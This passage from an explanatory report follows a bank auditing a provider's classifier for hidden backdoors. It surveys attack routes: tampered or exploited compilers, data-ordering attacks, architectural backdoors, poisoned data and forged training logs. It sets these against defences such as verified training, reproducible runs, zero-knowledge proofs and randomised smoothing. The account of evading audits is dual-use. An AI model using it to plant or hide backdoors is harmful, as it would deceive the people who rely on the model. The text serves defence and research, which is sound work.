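1. Translate the source with a second, independent compiler. The result is a compiler that behaves as the source specifies, although its machine code looks different because another compiler produced it.
2. Use this new compiler to translate the same source again.
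3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler is an accurate translation of its own source, the two files should be identical, because compilers that behave the same way produced them from the same source. Thompson's tampered compiler would fail the comparison. The method requires that compiling the same source always gives the same result and that the second compiler hasn't been tampered with in the same way. It takes little effort if a suitable second compiler exists. A match shows only that the machine code corresponds to the source, so someone still has to read the source.

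### Compilers for neural networks

A trained network usually also passes through a compiler, which converts it into fast code for a particular chip. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) used TVM, a compiler common in industry, to show that a tampered compiler can add a backdoor at this stage. The data, weights and architecture don't contain the backdoor, because the compiler adds it after training.

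The trigger is a pattern of repetition, such as particular gaps between occurrences of the word "and". It worked every time and had no effect on other inputs. Finding the image trigger would take about 300 correct yes-or-no guesses, which makes a search infeasible. The text trigger would take only 22, which means about 4 million possibilities. Clifford and colleagues consider that enough to defeat a search, but a patient auditor who already knew the style of the trigger could probably try them all.

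Such a backdoor could reach the bank in a model Snoogle had already compiled, in a downloaded compiler, or in code someone contributed to an honest compiler project. The last two are realistic, since an attacker once slipped a malicious component into PyTorch, a machine learning toolkit with millions of downloads a month. To find the backdoor in the delivered program, an auditor would have to work backwards from machine code, which is slow and expensive. It is much cheaper to ask Snoogle for the uncompiled network and compile it with tools the bank chose. This protects the bank from Snoogle, but not from whoever wrote those tools.

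A compiler that nobody has tampered with can still activate a backdoor. Compilers change the order of calculations to save time, which slightly changes the results. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes networks that magnify these differences. They behave normally before compilation, even on inputs with the trigger, and have a working backdoor afterwards. On clean inputs, the two versions agreed every time. Diverse double-compiling wouldn't help here, because the compiler does what its source specifies. Clifford and colleagues mention a similar attack in which the backdoor becomes active only when someone rounds the weights to save memory. In both cases, the auditor has to repeat the tests on the compiled or rounded version that the bank will run, using the same settings. This roughly doubles the work of an audit, and adds more if the bank uses several kinds of chip.

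### The order of the examples

Training code normally shuffles the examples, divides them into small batches and adjusts the weights after each batch. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues found in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) that an attacker who controls which examples go into each batch can plant a backdoor without altering the examples themselves.

After each batch, training changes the weights by −η∇*L*, where ∇*L* is the gradient of the average error on that batch and η is the learning rate. Very different batches can have similar gradients. An attacker can therefore work out the gradient that a batch of poisoned images would produce, then look for ordinary images whose combined gradient is close to it. Training on the ordinary images changes the weights in nearly the same way as training on the poisoned ones. Larger datasets make this easier because they offer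 more combinations of images.

On a standard set of small images, ordinary data poisoning produced a trigger that worked 99% of the time. Reordering clean data produced one that worked 91% of the time when the attacker could see the model during training, and 68% when the attacker had to use a substitute model. These two rates varied between runs, with standard deviations of 13 and 19 points.

Publishing the dataset wouldn't expose this attack, because every example is genuine. Publishing the code might not either, since Shumailov and colleagues point out that the tampering could take place in the operating system, the disk or the storage network. A published record of which examples went into which batch would help. For 50,000 images and 100 passes through the data, it would take up only about 20 megabytes. An auditor can check in seconds whether the order matches what the shuffling program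 produces from the stated random numbers.

That check has two weaknesses. The training program would record the order of images it requested even if the disk supplied the wrong ones, so it has to record a fingerprint of each batch as it arrives. The trainer can also write a false record, which an auditor could expose only by repeating the training. Records of randomness can also be wrong by accident. Tang and colleagues discovered that a published family of models, supposedly trained from different random starting weights, had not been, and they had to train replacements.

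### Backdoors in the architecture

The bank could discard Snoogle's weights and retrain the network with its own data, computers and random numbers. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues designed a backdoor that survives this retraining. The network's layout includes an extra path from the input to the output that responds to a trigger. Retraining changes the weights but leaves the path in place. An attacker could publish the code for a useful-looking architecture and wait for others to adopt it.

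According to Clifford and colleagues, this first version couldn't make the network give an answer chosen by the attacker. Harry Langford and colleagues later showed how to design an architecture that detects any chosen trigger. Shared servers often process several users' inputs together. According to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a tampered architecture on these servers could leak one user's results to another or change them.

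Disclosure works better against this attack than against the other software attacks, because the whole mechanism appears in the network's definition. An auditor who recognises it needs no trigger or statistics, but recognising it is difficult. When Langford and colleagues showed network definitions to machine learning developers, the developers identified the suspicious components as backdoors only 37% of the time. According to the survey, software that designs architectures automatically produces layouts so complicated that a stray path is hard to notice. Comparing the network with published designs, as Reese and colleagues suggested, works for a standard architecture, because a program can quickly list every difference. The bank can therefore make this check easier by insisting on a well-known architecture.

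### Which disclosure reveals which kind of tampering

The table includes tampered random numbers and weights altered after training so that it covers methods available to a dishonest trainer as well as those available to the trainer's suppliers.

| Route of tampering | Disclosure that would reveal it | What the auditor has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples with wrong labels | Training data | Rank examples by how implausible their labels are and read the worst; cheap |
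| Poisoned examples with correct labels | Training data and the original records | Compare the two; cheap if the originals are available and clean |
| A few hundred documents in a web collection | The full collection, with the source of each document | Filter out nearly all the poison; expensive and unreliable |
| A trait hidden in data from another model | That model and the instructions it received | Read the instructions, then audit the model; as hard as the original audit if the trait is in its weights |
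| Tampered random numbers | None that is sure to work; the numbers can look normal | Supply the numbers instead of inspecting them |
| Order of clean examples | A fingerprint of every batch, and the random numbers used for shuffling | Check the order against the numbers; cheap if the record is genuine |
| Extra path in the architecture | The network's definition | Compare it with a published design; cheap for standard designs, difficult for new ones |
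| Weights altered after training | Everything needed to repeat the run | Repeat the training and compare; expensive |
| Tampered compiler for networks | The uncompiled network, or the compiler's source and machine code | Compile the network independently; cheap, but moves the trust to another compiler |
| Network that exploits an honest compiler or rounding | The exact version in use and its settings | Repeat every test on that version; moderate |
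| Compiler that reproduces its own tampering | The compiler's source and machine code | Diverse double-compiling, then read the source; moderate |

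## Whether verifying the training run closes the gap

No disclosure is certain to reveal that Snoogle tampered with the random numbers, but the bank can prevent Snoogle from choosing them. More generally, the bank could ask for evidence of how Snoogle produced the weights instead of searching the finished weights for tampering. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest this kind of verified training as one defense against the backdoors they constructed. It works well if the bank has already decided what to train and on which data, but much less well if the bank hired Snoogle to make those decisions.

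### A valid proof with dishonest random numbers

A training program takes data *D* and a list of random numbers *r*, and returns weights *W* = Train(*D*, *r*). Suppose Snoogle proves beyond doubt that it ran the agreed program on the agreed data. The bank then knows that

*W* = Train(*D*, *r*) for some *r*.

The cosine backdoor satisfies this condition, because Snoogle tampers only with the random first-layer weights, which are part of *r*. It can therefore hand over a backdoored classifier together with a perfectly valid proof. The bank needs a stronger statement, in which *r* comes from somewhere Snoogle doesn't control. Goldwasser and colleagues name three ways to get one:

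1. The bank supplies the random numbers as part of the input.
2. Snoogle proves that it sampled them properly.
3. Several servers, at least one of them honest, generate the numbers together.

For the second option, Snoogle has to derive its random numbers from values it couldn't choose. Statistical tests aren't enough, because the tampered numbers pass every feasible test too. Snoogle could publish a fingerprint of its code and data, wait for the next few national lottery draws, and compute all its random numbers from the results by a fixed public rule.

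The third option uses a coin-flipping protocol, an idea the cryptographer Manuel Blum introduced in 1981. Each server picks a random string of bits and publishes a commitment to it, a fingerprint that hides the string but prevents the server from changing it later. Once all the commitments are public, the servers reveal their strings and add them up bit by bit, keeping only whether each total is odd or even. If even one string is truly random, so is the result. Without the commitments, the last server to reveal its string could choose one that produces any result. Even with them, that server can work out the result early and block it by withholding its string, so the servers need a rule for refusals, such as excluding the server that refused and starting again.

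The bank doesn't need this protocol to protect itself, because it can trust its own random numbers. But a regulator who suspects the bank of colluding with Snoogle can't trust the bank's numbers, and neither can a second bank that buys the classifier later.

### A seed that the bank chooses

In practice the bank would supply a seed, a short random number that a public generator expands into as many random-looking numbers as training needs. A seed of 256 bits is enough, and the bank could make one by tossing a coin 256 times.

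Take the earlier example of a classifier with 10,000 inputs and 1,000 features, where Snoogle has a key *s* of length 20 that it fixed before it learned the seed. The key works if ⟨*a*, *s*⟩ is close to a half-integer for every first-layer vector *a*. Suppose that "close" means within 0.01 on either side. For an honest vector, the inner product is typically around 20 in size, so its fractional part is spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. It lands between 0.49 and 0.51 with a probability of about 0.02. The probability that all 1,000 vectors fit the key is about

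0.02^1,000 ≈ 10^−1,699.

If Snoogle waits until it has seen the vectors before looking for a key that fits them, there will almost certainly be none to find. If a key alters 100 of the 10,000 entries and each altered entry is a 32-bit number, there are only about 10^1,205 possible keys, and the expected number that fit is about 10^−494. Choosing the seed wouldn't help Snoogle enough, because there are only about 10^77 seeds of 256 bits.

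These figures assume that the generator's output behaves like truly random numbers. So for this backdoor, who designed the generator matters more than who picked the seed. The bank should still pick the seed, because other kinds of cheating need less luck. If one seed in 500 produces a classifier that approves a certain friend of Snoogle's, Snoogle could train 500 classifiers and deliver that one.

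The bank can check the first layer without cryptography. Training never changes these weights, so the bank can run the generator and compare its 10 million numbers with the weights in the network, which takes about a second. Both sides must use exactly the same generator. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA graphics chip and an Apple graphics chip produce three different sequences from the same seed. Their generator calculates the *i*-th number directly from the seed and *i*, so the result doesn't depend on the hardware or how it divides up the work.

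Verifying the training run rules out tampering with the seed, but it does almost nothing to prevent fraud, because a classifier trained from an honestly chosen seed is just as fragile.

### When honest networks contain keys too

An honest seed works against the near-null backdoor for a different reason. This backdoor lets its owner change an input without changing the network's output. The honest matrices that Bogdanov and colleagues study contain near-null vectors too, but if the matrix comes from the bank's seed, nobody knows one at the start, so Snoogle would have to search for one like everyone else.

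Trying many seeds gives Snoogle no real advantage here either. In the earlier example with 100 columns and 10 rows, a vector that Snoogle fixed in advance is near-null for about one seed in 10²⁸. An outsider guessing vectors for a fixed matrix also succeeds about once in 10²⁸ guesses, so both face the same amount of work.

Studying the matrix reveals almost nothing about where it came from, but anyone with the seed can check its origin in seconds. This is the best argument for verifying how a model was made. It applies directly to the two backdoors with the strongest proofs, because both depend on weights that training never changes. In an ordinary network, training changes every weight, so the bank has to check the whole run.

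### Repeating the run

The most direct check is to train the network again from the same seed, data and code, and compare the results. This may take a few hours of rented computing time for a small loan classifier, but for a large network it means paying again for the computation that the bank outsourced because it couldn't do it itself.

The bank could instead hire two companies to run the same training and act as referee only if their results disagree. *Verde* (2025) describes this approach, called refereed delegation. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) explains how to settle a dispute with a binary search. Both companies save a fingerprint of the weights after every update, and the referee compares the fingerprints from halfway through the run. If they match, the disagreement began in the second half; if not, it began in the first. The referee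 then searches that half in the same way. For a run of 80,000 updates, the referee needs 17 comparisons to find the first update on which the companies differ, and repeats only that update. The bank gets the right answer as long as one company is honest, though the two could collude.

All of this requires honest runs to agree exactly, and normally they don't. Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order of the calculations can change the final result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Starting from 100 and adding 0.4 twice gives 100, because each sum rounds back down. Adding 0.4 and 0.4 first gives 0.8, and then 100.8 rounds up to 101. Graphics chips (GPUs) split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different GPU models split them differently. *Optimistic Verifiable Training* notes that two networks trained on different types of GPU can end up with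 different weights even with the same seed and data order.

An auditor could tolerate small differences, but a dishonest trainer can exploit the tolerance. If the auditor accepts any update in which each weight is within a millionth of the expected value, a trainer who always errs in the same direction could shift a weight by as much as 10% over 100,000 updates. Honest rounding errors mostly cancel out. Requiring the results to match bit for bit would be much safer.

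### What exact reproduction costs

Training can now be made to give the same result twice on the same type of machine with fairly little overhead. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) reports an overhead of 20 to 30% for the general deterministic setting in PyTorch, the most widely used training software. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), that setting guarantees the same result only within one release of the software on one platform. DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese language model, has a training system that is deterministic from end to end, according to the same paper. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) report that choosing deterministic methods for each operation slowed the training of a seven-billion-weight model on eight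 GPUs by only 1.6 to 8.2%.

The medical paper also replaces the random starting weights with ones calculated from a fixed formula, and gets identical weights on four different GPU models. A trainer who has to use a published formula can't choose the starting weights. This wouldn't work for random Fourier features, because the method itself depends on randomness, and ordinary training would still need a seed for shuffling the data.

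Exact agreement across different kinds of hardware matters more to an outside auditor, who may not own the trainer's machines. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn trained a language model with 1.61 billion weights so that anyone can repeat any update on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same bits. They fixed the order of every sum, the order of the data and how the machines combine their results. They published the data, the code, the weights from every 100th update, and a fingerprint for each of the 80,957 updates. The run took 29.5 days on 48 GPUs.

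They say that reproducibility made training about five times slower than well-optimised PyTorch. That comparison leaves out the time spent calculating the fingerprints, which the real run did after every update. With that time included, their figures imply that training was nearly seven times slower. But most of this slowdown may soon disappear. *CertiSum* (November 2026) gets identical results on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs when training with four-bit numbers, and this is often faster than ordinary training with 16-bit numbers.

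Nobody can repeat the whole Gensyn run on a home computer, so Donaghy and colleagues propose that many volunteers each check some of the updates. The guarantee is complete only once volunteers have repeated every update. They also depend on Gensyn's proprietary library of reproducible operations. If the library contained a backdoor, every volunteer would reproduce it bit for bit, just as every copy of Thompson's tampered compiler reproduced his backdoor. A second library that somebody else wrote to the same specification would provide a much stronger check.

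### Logs and spot checks

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to check a training run without repeating all of it. The trainer saves the weights at intervals and records which examples it used between saves. The auditor picks some of these intervals, repeats the training from the weights saved at the start of each, and accepts the run if the results are close enough to the weights saved at the end. Jia and colleagues argued that forging these records would take at least as much work as training the network.

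Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, showed that forging a training record can take much less work than training the model. They started from the finished weights, made up a series of intermediate ones, and then adjusted training examples until each appeared to produce the next set of weights. The method is similar to searching for an adversarial example, but the target is a set of weights instead of a wrong answer. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that a later paper, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), found systemic weaknesses, and that fixing them depends on understanding better how training works.

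A bank with its own copy of the data could look for altered examples, which would make this forgery harder. But Snoogle may not need to forge anything. Jia and colleagues designed their method to stop thieves from claiming to have trained a model and to catch workers who return incorrect results, whereas Snoogle did train the classifier. If it chose tampered starting weights and then trained honestly, its log would be genuine and would pass every check.

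In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a proof of training data. A network temporarily fits the examples it has just seen unusually well, so an auditor with the intermediate weights can test whether each version fits the data that the trainer says it had just processed unusually well. They also had the trainer fix the starting weights and the order of the data to prevent the known forgeries. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* notes that Choi and her colleagues tested the method against only one attack at a time.

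This method is good at showing that the trainer used the declared data, but much worse at ruling out the use of other data. A network that remembers every declared example may also have learned from a few hundred undeclared ones. Liu and Sharma (2026) compared this method with their own in *Training Witnesses* and found that this one couldn't reliably detect added data. That is a serious weakness, because 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

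Liu and Sharma's system works as follows:

1. The auditor supplies, or at least knows, the complete starting state.
2. After every update, a program on the trainer's machine records fingerprints of the weights and the data in a signed log. Each entry depends on the one before, so nobody can change an old entry without breaking the chain.
3. The program repeats a random 1% of the updates and checks that they follow the declared procedure.

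Training a language model with 2.02 billion weights this way took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. When Liu and Sharma scattered undeclared data through the run in amounts that could poison a model, the system detected it almost every time.

Random checks are much better at catching repeated cheating than a single instance. If Snoogle falsifies 300 updates and each has a 1% chance of being checked, it escapes about 5% of the time, compared with 99% if it falsifies only one. One falsified update is enough for attacks like Sparse Backdoor, which adds its signal to a finished network in a single step that Snoogle could record as an ordinary update. The bank could respond by always checking the last update and any update that moved the weights unusually far.

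The bank also has to trust the program that keeps the log, which runs on a computer that Snoogle controls. Liu and Sharma scramble the program's code and assume that the trainer can't forge its behaviour. They could replace this assumption with a cryptographic proof, but chose scrambling because it is faster. Snoogle could also supply tampered starting weights, even if the auditor knows what those weights are. Generating them from the bank's seed would prevent this.

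### Proofs instead of repetition

A cryptographic proof can cover every update and doesn't require the auditor to repeat any of them. This is possible because checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Suppose Snoogle tells the bank that multiplying two matrices *A* and *B*, each with 1,000 rows and columns, gives *C*. Working this out in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. The bank can instead pick a random vector *v* and test whether

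*A*(*Bv*) = *Cv*,

which takes only three million. If any entry of *C* is wrong, the two sides almost certainly differ. Rūsiņš Freivalds published this test in the 1970s, and modern proof systems extend the same principle to entire calculations.

In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the trainer commits to the data and the weights, then proves, without revealing either, that the stated procedure produces those weights from that data. Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, gave the first formal definition and demonstrated it on logistic regression, a much simpler method than a neural network. *zkDL* (2023) presented the first such proof for deep learning, and *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) introduced Kaizen, which extends its proof after each update, so the trainer needn't decide in advance how long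 to train.

Later systems handle much larger models, but prove only the training of the small set of weights that LoRA fine-tuning adds. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes one such system, and Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report the computational overhead of another, VeriLoRA. The figures below come from different hardware and security levels, so only their rough sizes are comparable.

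| System | What it trains | Reported time to prove one update |
|---|---|---|
| zkDL | A network with 10 million weights | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen | VGG-11, an older image network | About 15 minutes |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | A small addition to a language model | 17 to 31 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | A small addition to models with 3 to 13 billion weights | 2 to 4 minutes |

Xia and colleagues say that proving an update with VeriLoRA takes about a thousand times as much work as making it. At four minutes each, 10,000 of these proofs would take almost a month. With Kaizen, they would take over three months. Proving a single update for a model with seven billion weights also uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, which fits on one GPU only because VeriLoRA works through the layers one at a time. Checking a finished proof usually takes seconds or less.

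*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this computation by proving less. The trainer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses test inputs, and the trainer proves how well the model does on them. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, however long the training had lasted. Committing to the weights first prevents the trainer from tailoring the model to the test, but a backdoored model can still pass a held-out test like this one.

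These proofs also cover a slightly different calculation from the one a GPU normally performs. The cryptography needs exact arithmetic, so the systems first convert the network's numbers into whole numbers. The proof is valid for the converted network. The bank should insist on running that version, because small numerical differences can activate a backdoor, as the attack through an honest compiler showed.

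Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design for proving the GPU's actual arithmetic, including rounding, for the largest models. The trainer would store fingerprints of its intermediate results during the run, while a device on the network independently recorded what the machines sent to one another. The auditor would later pick updates at random and ask for proofs about them. They estimate that this would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training and that a working prototype would take about three years. Nobody has built it, and they list 13 unsolved problems. They say nobody has demonstrated a proof of a training update for a network with at least a million weights, which is hard to reconcile with zkDL's ten million.

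Their design also checks only a random sample of each update. Checking 4,605 random entries of a table is almost certain to detect tampering that affects 1% of them, but would miss a change to one entry in a million more than 99% of the time. The trainer also commits to its own starting weights, which stops it from changing them later but doesn't show that it chose them honestly, so an auditor worried about backdoors would have to add one of the three repairs. The proposal is mainly for governments that want to know how much computing power a company used, and for that purpose the origin of the random numbers hardly matters.

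The bank's own case is easier than any of these. A loan application is a row in a table, and for tables many companies use XGBoost instead of a neural network. XGBoost combines many small decision trees. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) presents the first zero-knowledge proof of training for it. XGBoost can also run without random numbers, in which case Snoogle would have none to tamper with. But a bank that has its own data and receives the finished trees has little need for secrecy, and XGBoost trains quickly, so repeating the run is probably a better check than a zero-knowledge proof.

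### When the provider also supplies the expertise

Verified training suits a bank that needs only someone else's computers. If the bank also relies on Snoogle's expertise, Snoogle chooses the program and data that the two agree on. Goldwasser and colleagues leave that case open, and they consider it a more serious problem than the considerable extra work that verification requires of the trainer.

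A proof that *W* = Train(*D*, *r*) gives the bank no reason to trust Snoogle's choice of Train or *D*. Snoogle could propose an architecture with an extra path that responds to a trigger, or buy a dataset containing poisoned but correctly labelled examples. It could then train with the bank's own seed, on reproducible hardware, and produce a valid proof. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* lists what its proof rules out, including swapped examples, skipped updates and altered settings. These are all departures from the declared plan, and Snoogle would not need to depart from a plan that already included the backdoor. The paper's proof also starts from an existing public model, so a backdoor in that model could survive a correctly proven fine-tuning run.

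Donaghy and colleagues say that an audit of their model shows exactly what went into it but doesn't remove any bias in the data. Their method can expose a backdoor that depends on undisclosed data. But if the poisoned examples are in the published data, every auditor who repeats the training will reproduce the backdoor.

Secrecy makes the problem worse. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) observes that zero-knowledge proofs of training hide the data and the weights but not the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. A company that sells expertise may be unwilling to reveal that procedure. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues solve this for the trainer by keeping the architecture private and giving the auditor only a fingerprint of it. That may be acceptable to a regulator who wants to measure computing power, but the bank could no longer compare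 the architecture with a published design.

Even so, verification limits where Snoogle can hide a backdoor. It prevents Snoogle from tampering with the random numbers or the finished weights, where a backdoor may escape any feasible inspection. Snoogle would have to tamper with the data, the code or the architecture instead, where an auditor has a better chance of finding the backdoor.

The bank can further reduce Snoogle's freedom by requiring it to use a published architecture and the bank's own records. It can have Snoogle commit to the full plan before the bank reveals the seed, so that Snoogle can't adapt the plan to the random numbers. It can also pay one company to design the classifier, another to train it, and a third to review the design.

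A reviewer must still judge choices that could be innocent or dishonest. Suppose Snoogle's plan rounds incomes to the nearest thousand but keeps loan amounts to the last dollar. There may be a good statistical reason for this, or Snoogle may want the classifier to distinguish a $20,000 loan from a $20,013 one. A proof of training would confirm that Snoogle followed the plan either way.

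## Whether outputs can be protected without finding the backdoor

Even if the bank can't tell why Snoogle rounds incomes but not loan amounts, it can change how it uses the classifier. Without knowing whether there is a backdoor, it could average the answers over noisy copies of each application, run the classifier on other applications and work out the answer from the results, or retrain part of the network. Several of these defences have proofs that hold even if Snoogle is dishonest, but that depend on how applications actually relate to repayment, how accurate the classifier is, and how far Snoogle can alter an application.

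### Certifying the classifier as delivered

A certificate that no small change to an input can flip the classifier's answer would make small triggers harmless without settling whether anyone had planted one. But if a backdoor is undetectable, a fast certifier must approve honest and backdoored classifiers at almost the same rate, by the argument of Goldwasser and colleagues. If it approved 90% of honest classifiers and no backdoored ones, its verdicts would detect the backdoor with an advantage of 0.9. A certifier that wrongly approves 1% of backdoored classifiers can therefore approve only about 1% of honest ones.

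Certificates for single applications have the same problem, because the auditor can pick an application at random and see whether the certifier approves it.

The argument requires an undetectable backdoor for a training procedure that produces robust classifiers when the trainer is honest. If the certifier can only send queries, the signature backdoor is enough, since it works with any classifier. If the certifier reads the weights, the obfuscated networks of 2024 are an example. The cosine classifiers are not, because they are fragile even when the trainer is honest. Nobody has built a backdoor for an ordinary robust network that stays undetectable when the certifier reads the weights.

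If a fast certifier for ordinary networks is never wrong and approves most networks from some training procedure, then no backdoor with a trigger inside the certified distance can be undetectable with respect to that procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues cite training methods meant to produce classifiers with such certificates. A bank that demands a certificate may not get one, but a correct certificate is valid no matter who trained the network.

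The argument also does not rule out certificates that use evidence beyond the weights, such as where the random numbers came from, or certificates about a modified version of the classifier.

### Averaging over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing modifies the classifier in this way. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter developed a well-known version in 2019 as a defence against adversarial examples, and Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a close relative for classifiers that nobody trusts. Instead of using the score *h*(*x*), which lies between −1 and +1, the bank uses

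*h̃*(*x*) = the average of *h*(*x* + *t*),

where *t* is random noise from the bell curve with standard deviation σ in every entry. The noisy copies of *x* form a cloud around it. If *x′* is much closer to *x* than σ, its cloud nearly coincides with the first one, so the two averages are nearly equal however strange *h* is. The exact guarantee is

|*h̃*(*x*) − *h̃*(*x′*)| ≤ 3.8 × ‖*x* − *x′*‖ / σ.

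Suppose the bank adds noise with a standard deviation of 500 dollars to the loan amount. Asking for 20,013 dollars instead of 20,000 can then change the average score by at most 0.1, so an application that scores −0.8 is still refused. The bank can't calculate the average exactly, but it can estimate it to within 0.1 about 99% of the time by scoring 1,000 noisy copies, however many entries the form has. This takes very little computation for a loan classifier but would take a lot for a large language model.

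The guarantee assumes nothing about the classifier, but accuracy is another matter. Noise also blurs real differences between applicants. Goldwasser and colleagues bound the increase in average error by

2*L*σ√N,

where N is the number of entries and *L* is the fastest rate at which the correct score can change as the application changes. The bound also assumes that applications are spread evenly over some region, which real ones aren't. The bank needn't rely on it, however, because it can run a held-out test on the smoothed classifier and see how much accuracy it has lost.

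Changing σ to improve the result of one formula worsens the result of the other. In the researchers' example, where the correct score changes very slowly, smoothing at most triples the error, and an attacker must flip a number of yes-or-no entries that grows like √N. But the constants are so poor that, if the error starts at 0.05, the form would need about nine billion entries before the guarantee covered a single flipped entry. A more careful calculation of how far the two clouds overlap brings this down to about 17 million, still far more than any loan form contains.

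Smoothing fails if the trigger is larger than the noise. If Snoogle can change the loan amount by 2,000 dollars, the bound on the change in score is 15, which rules out nothing because scores only range from −1 to +1. Snoogle may also know how much noise the bank adds and prepare for it. The basic signature backdoor is fragile. If the noise flips each bit with a probability of 1%, a 512-bit signature survives intact in only 0.6% of the copies. But Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an error-correcting code can fix this. If Snoogle writes every bit three times and the classifier takes the majority, the signature survives in about 86% of the copies. The trigger grows to 1,536 bits, which would still be hard to see in a photograph. Snoogle would also have to sign a short coded message instead of the whole application, since the noise changes the application too.

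Smoothing doesn't protect the cosine classifier either. The key in the earlier example has length 20, so smoothing would require noise with a standard deviation well above 20 in each entry. But a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of the 10,000 entries is already enough to scramble the features. With the noise required for smoothing, the average score would be close to zero for every application, altered or not.

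### Asking about other applications

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) raises a more basic objection to smoothing. Smoothing ensures that similar applications get similar answers, but it relies on the classifier's answers near the application in question, and those can all be wrong. Snoogle could build a classifier that approves its owner's nephew and everyone whose application resembles his. These applications are too small a share of the total to hurt the classifier's accuracy, and all the noisy copies of the nephew's application would be approved.

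Their alternative is to query the classifier only on random applications and to calculate the answer for the real one from the results. The idea goes back to work from the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program *P* is meant to compute a linear function, one for which *f*(*x* + *r*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*r*), and gives wrong answers on a secret 1% of inputs. Suppose also that the arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock. To find *f*(*x*), pick a random *r* and calculate

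*P*(*x* + *r*) − *P*(*r*).

Taken separately, *r* and *x* + *r* are completely random inputs, whatever *x* is. Each of the two answers therefore has a 1% chance of being wrong, and their difference has at most a 2% chance. Repeating this 11 times with fresh random numbers and taking the most common result reduces the chance of an error to below 3 in 100 million. The program never receives *x*, so it makes no difference whether *x* is on the secret list.

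Loan applications don't wrap around. Adding a random application to a real one could give an income far outside the normal range, where an accurate classifier might still answer anything. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues therefore use a different procedure for ordinary numbers:

1. Pick a random point *u* in the region of permitted inputs, with every part of the region equally likely.
2. Draw a line from *x* through *u* to the edge of the region, and pick a second point *v* on it.
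3. Take the model's scores at *u* and *v*, and extend the straight line through them back to *x*.

If *u* is at distance *r* from *x* and *v* is at distance *r′*, the estimate is

(*r* · *f*(*v*) − *r′* · *f*(*u*)) / (*r* − *r′*).

For example, with scores of 0.696 at distance 0.98 and 0.690 at distance 0.95, the estimate at *x* is 0.5.

The second point has to be as random as the first, so the bank can't pick it evenly along the line. In a ball with 100 dimensions, only 1/2¹⁰⁰ of the volume lies within half a radius of the centre. If *x* were at the centre, an even choice would land in that region half the time, and Snoogle could corrupt the whole region without affecting the model's accuracy. The bank instead needs a rule that strongly favours points near the edge.

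This makes the estimate very sensitive to error. Both points are usually near the edge and close to each other, so a small error in either score tilts the line considerably. In the example above, an error of 0.001 at *v* changes the estimate by 0.033. In n dimensions, the method typically magnifies errors about n times. The bank discards pairs that would magnify them more than 4n times, which leaves at least one pair in eight. It then takes the median of the remaining estimates.

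Suppose the model's scores and the linear function each differ noticeably from the real labels on at most 1% of inputs. Then at most 4% of pairs include a bad value. Even if the bank keeps all of those, they make up at most 4/12.5, or 32%, of the pairs that remain, which is less than half, so the median is still close to the right answer. This holds for every *x*, including one that Snoogle chose after studying the model and the defence.

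### What must be true of the real labels

The theorem relies on strong assumptions. To guarantee a final score within δ of the right one, it requires the real labels to lie within δ/(20n) of a linear function on 99% of inputs, and the model's scores to be equally close to the labels. With n = 100 input variables and δ = 0.1, this tolerance is 0.00005. Few quantities that a bank would want to predict are that close to linear. The theorem also requires the inputs to be spread evenly over a region, but in real loan applications high incomes tend to go with large loans.

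Snoogle can also still choose where the score falls within the permitted error, which is enough to change the decision on an application close to the cutoff. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have a second version for cases where the real labels are a linear function plus ordinary random noise. It uses some labelled records to estimate and remove any systematic shift in the scores, so Snoogle can't raise or lower the expected score for a chosen applicant. With n inputs, the magnification of errors falls from about n to about n^0.9, or from 100 to 63 for 100 inputs.

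The method extends to curved relationships by using more points on each line, but the model must then be extremely accurate. For a formula with squares and products of 100 inputs, it would have to be about four billion times more accurate than the final answer. Some of this extra accuracy seems unavoidable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe a function that equals 1 at the centre of a high-dimensional ball and is almost zero nearly everywhere else. A model that always answers zero is accurate on almost every input but completely wrong at the centre, and querying it reveals nothing about the mistake.

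Their result for yes-or-no inputs relies on the fact that any function of yes-or-no answers is a weighted sum of parities. A parity depends only on whether the number of yeses among certain questions is odd or even. Suppose the true labels follow a function in which every parity that matters has a weight of at least τ. The bank queries Snoogle's model to find out which parities matter, then discards the model and estimates their weights from its own labelled records. Every sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list of parities, so the final classifier has almost exactly the same distribution whether or not Snoogle's model had a backdoor.

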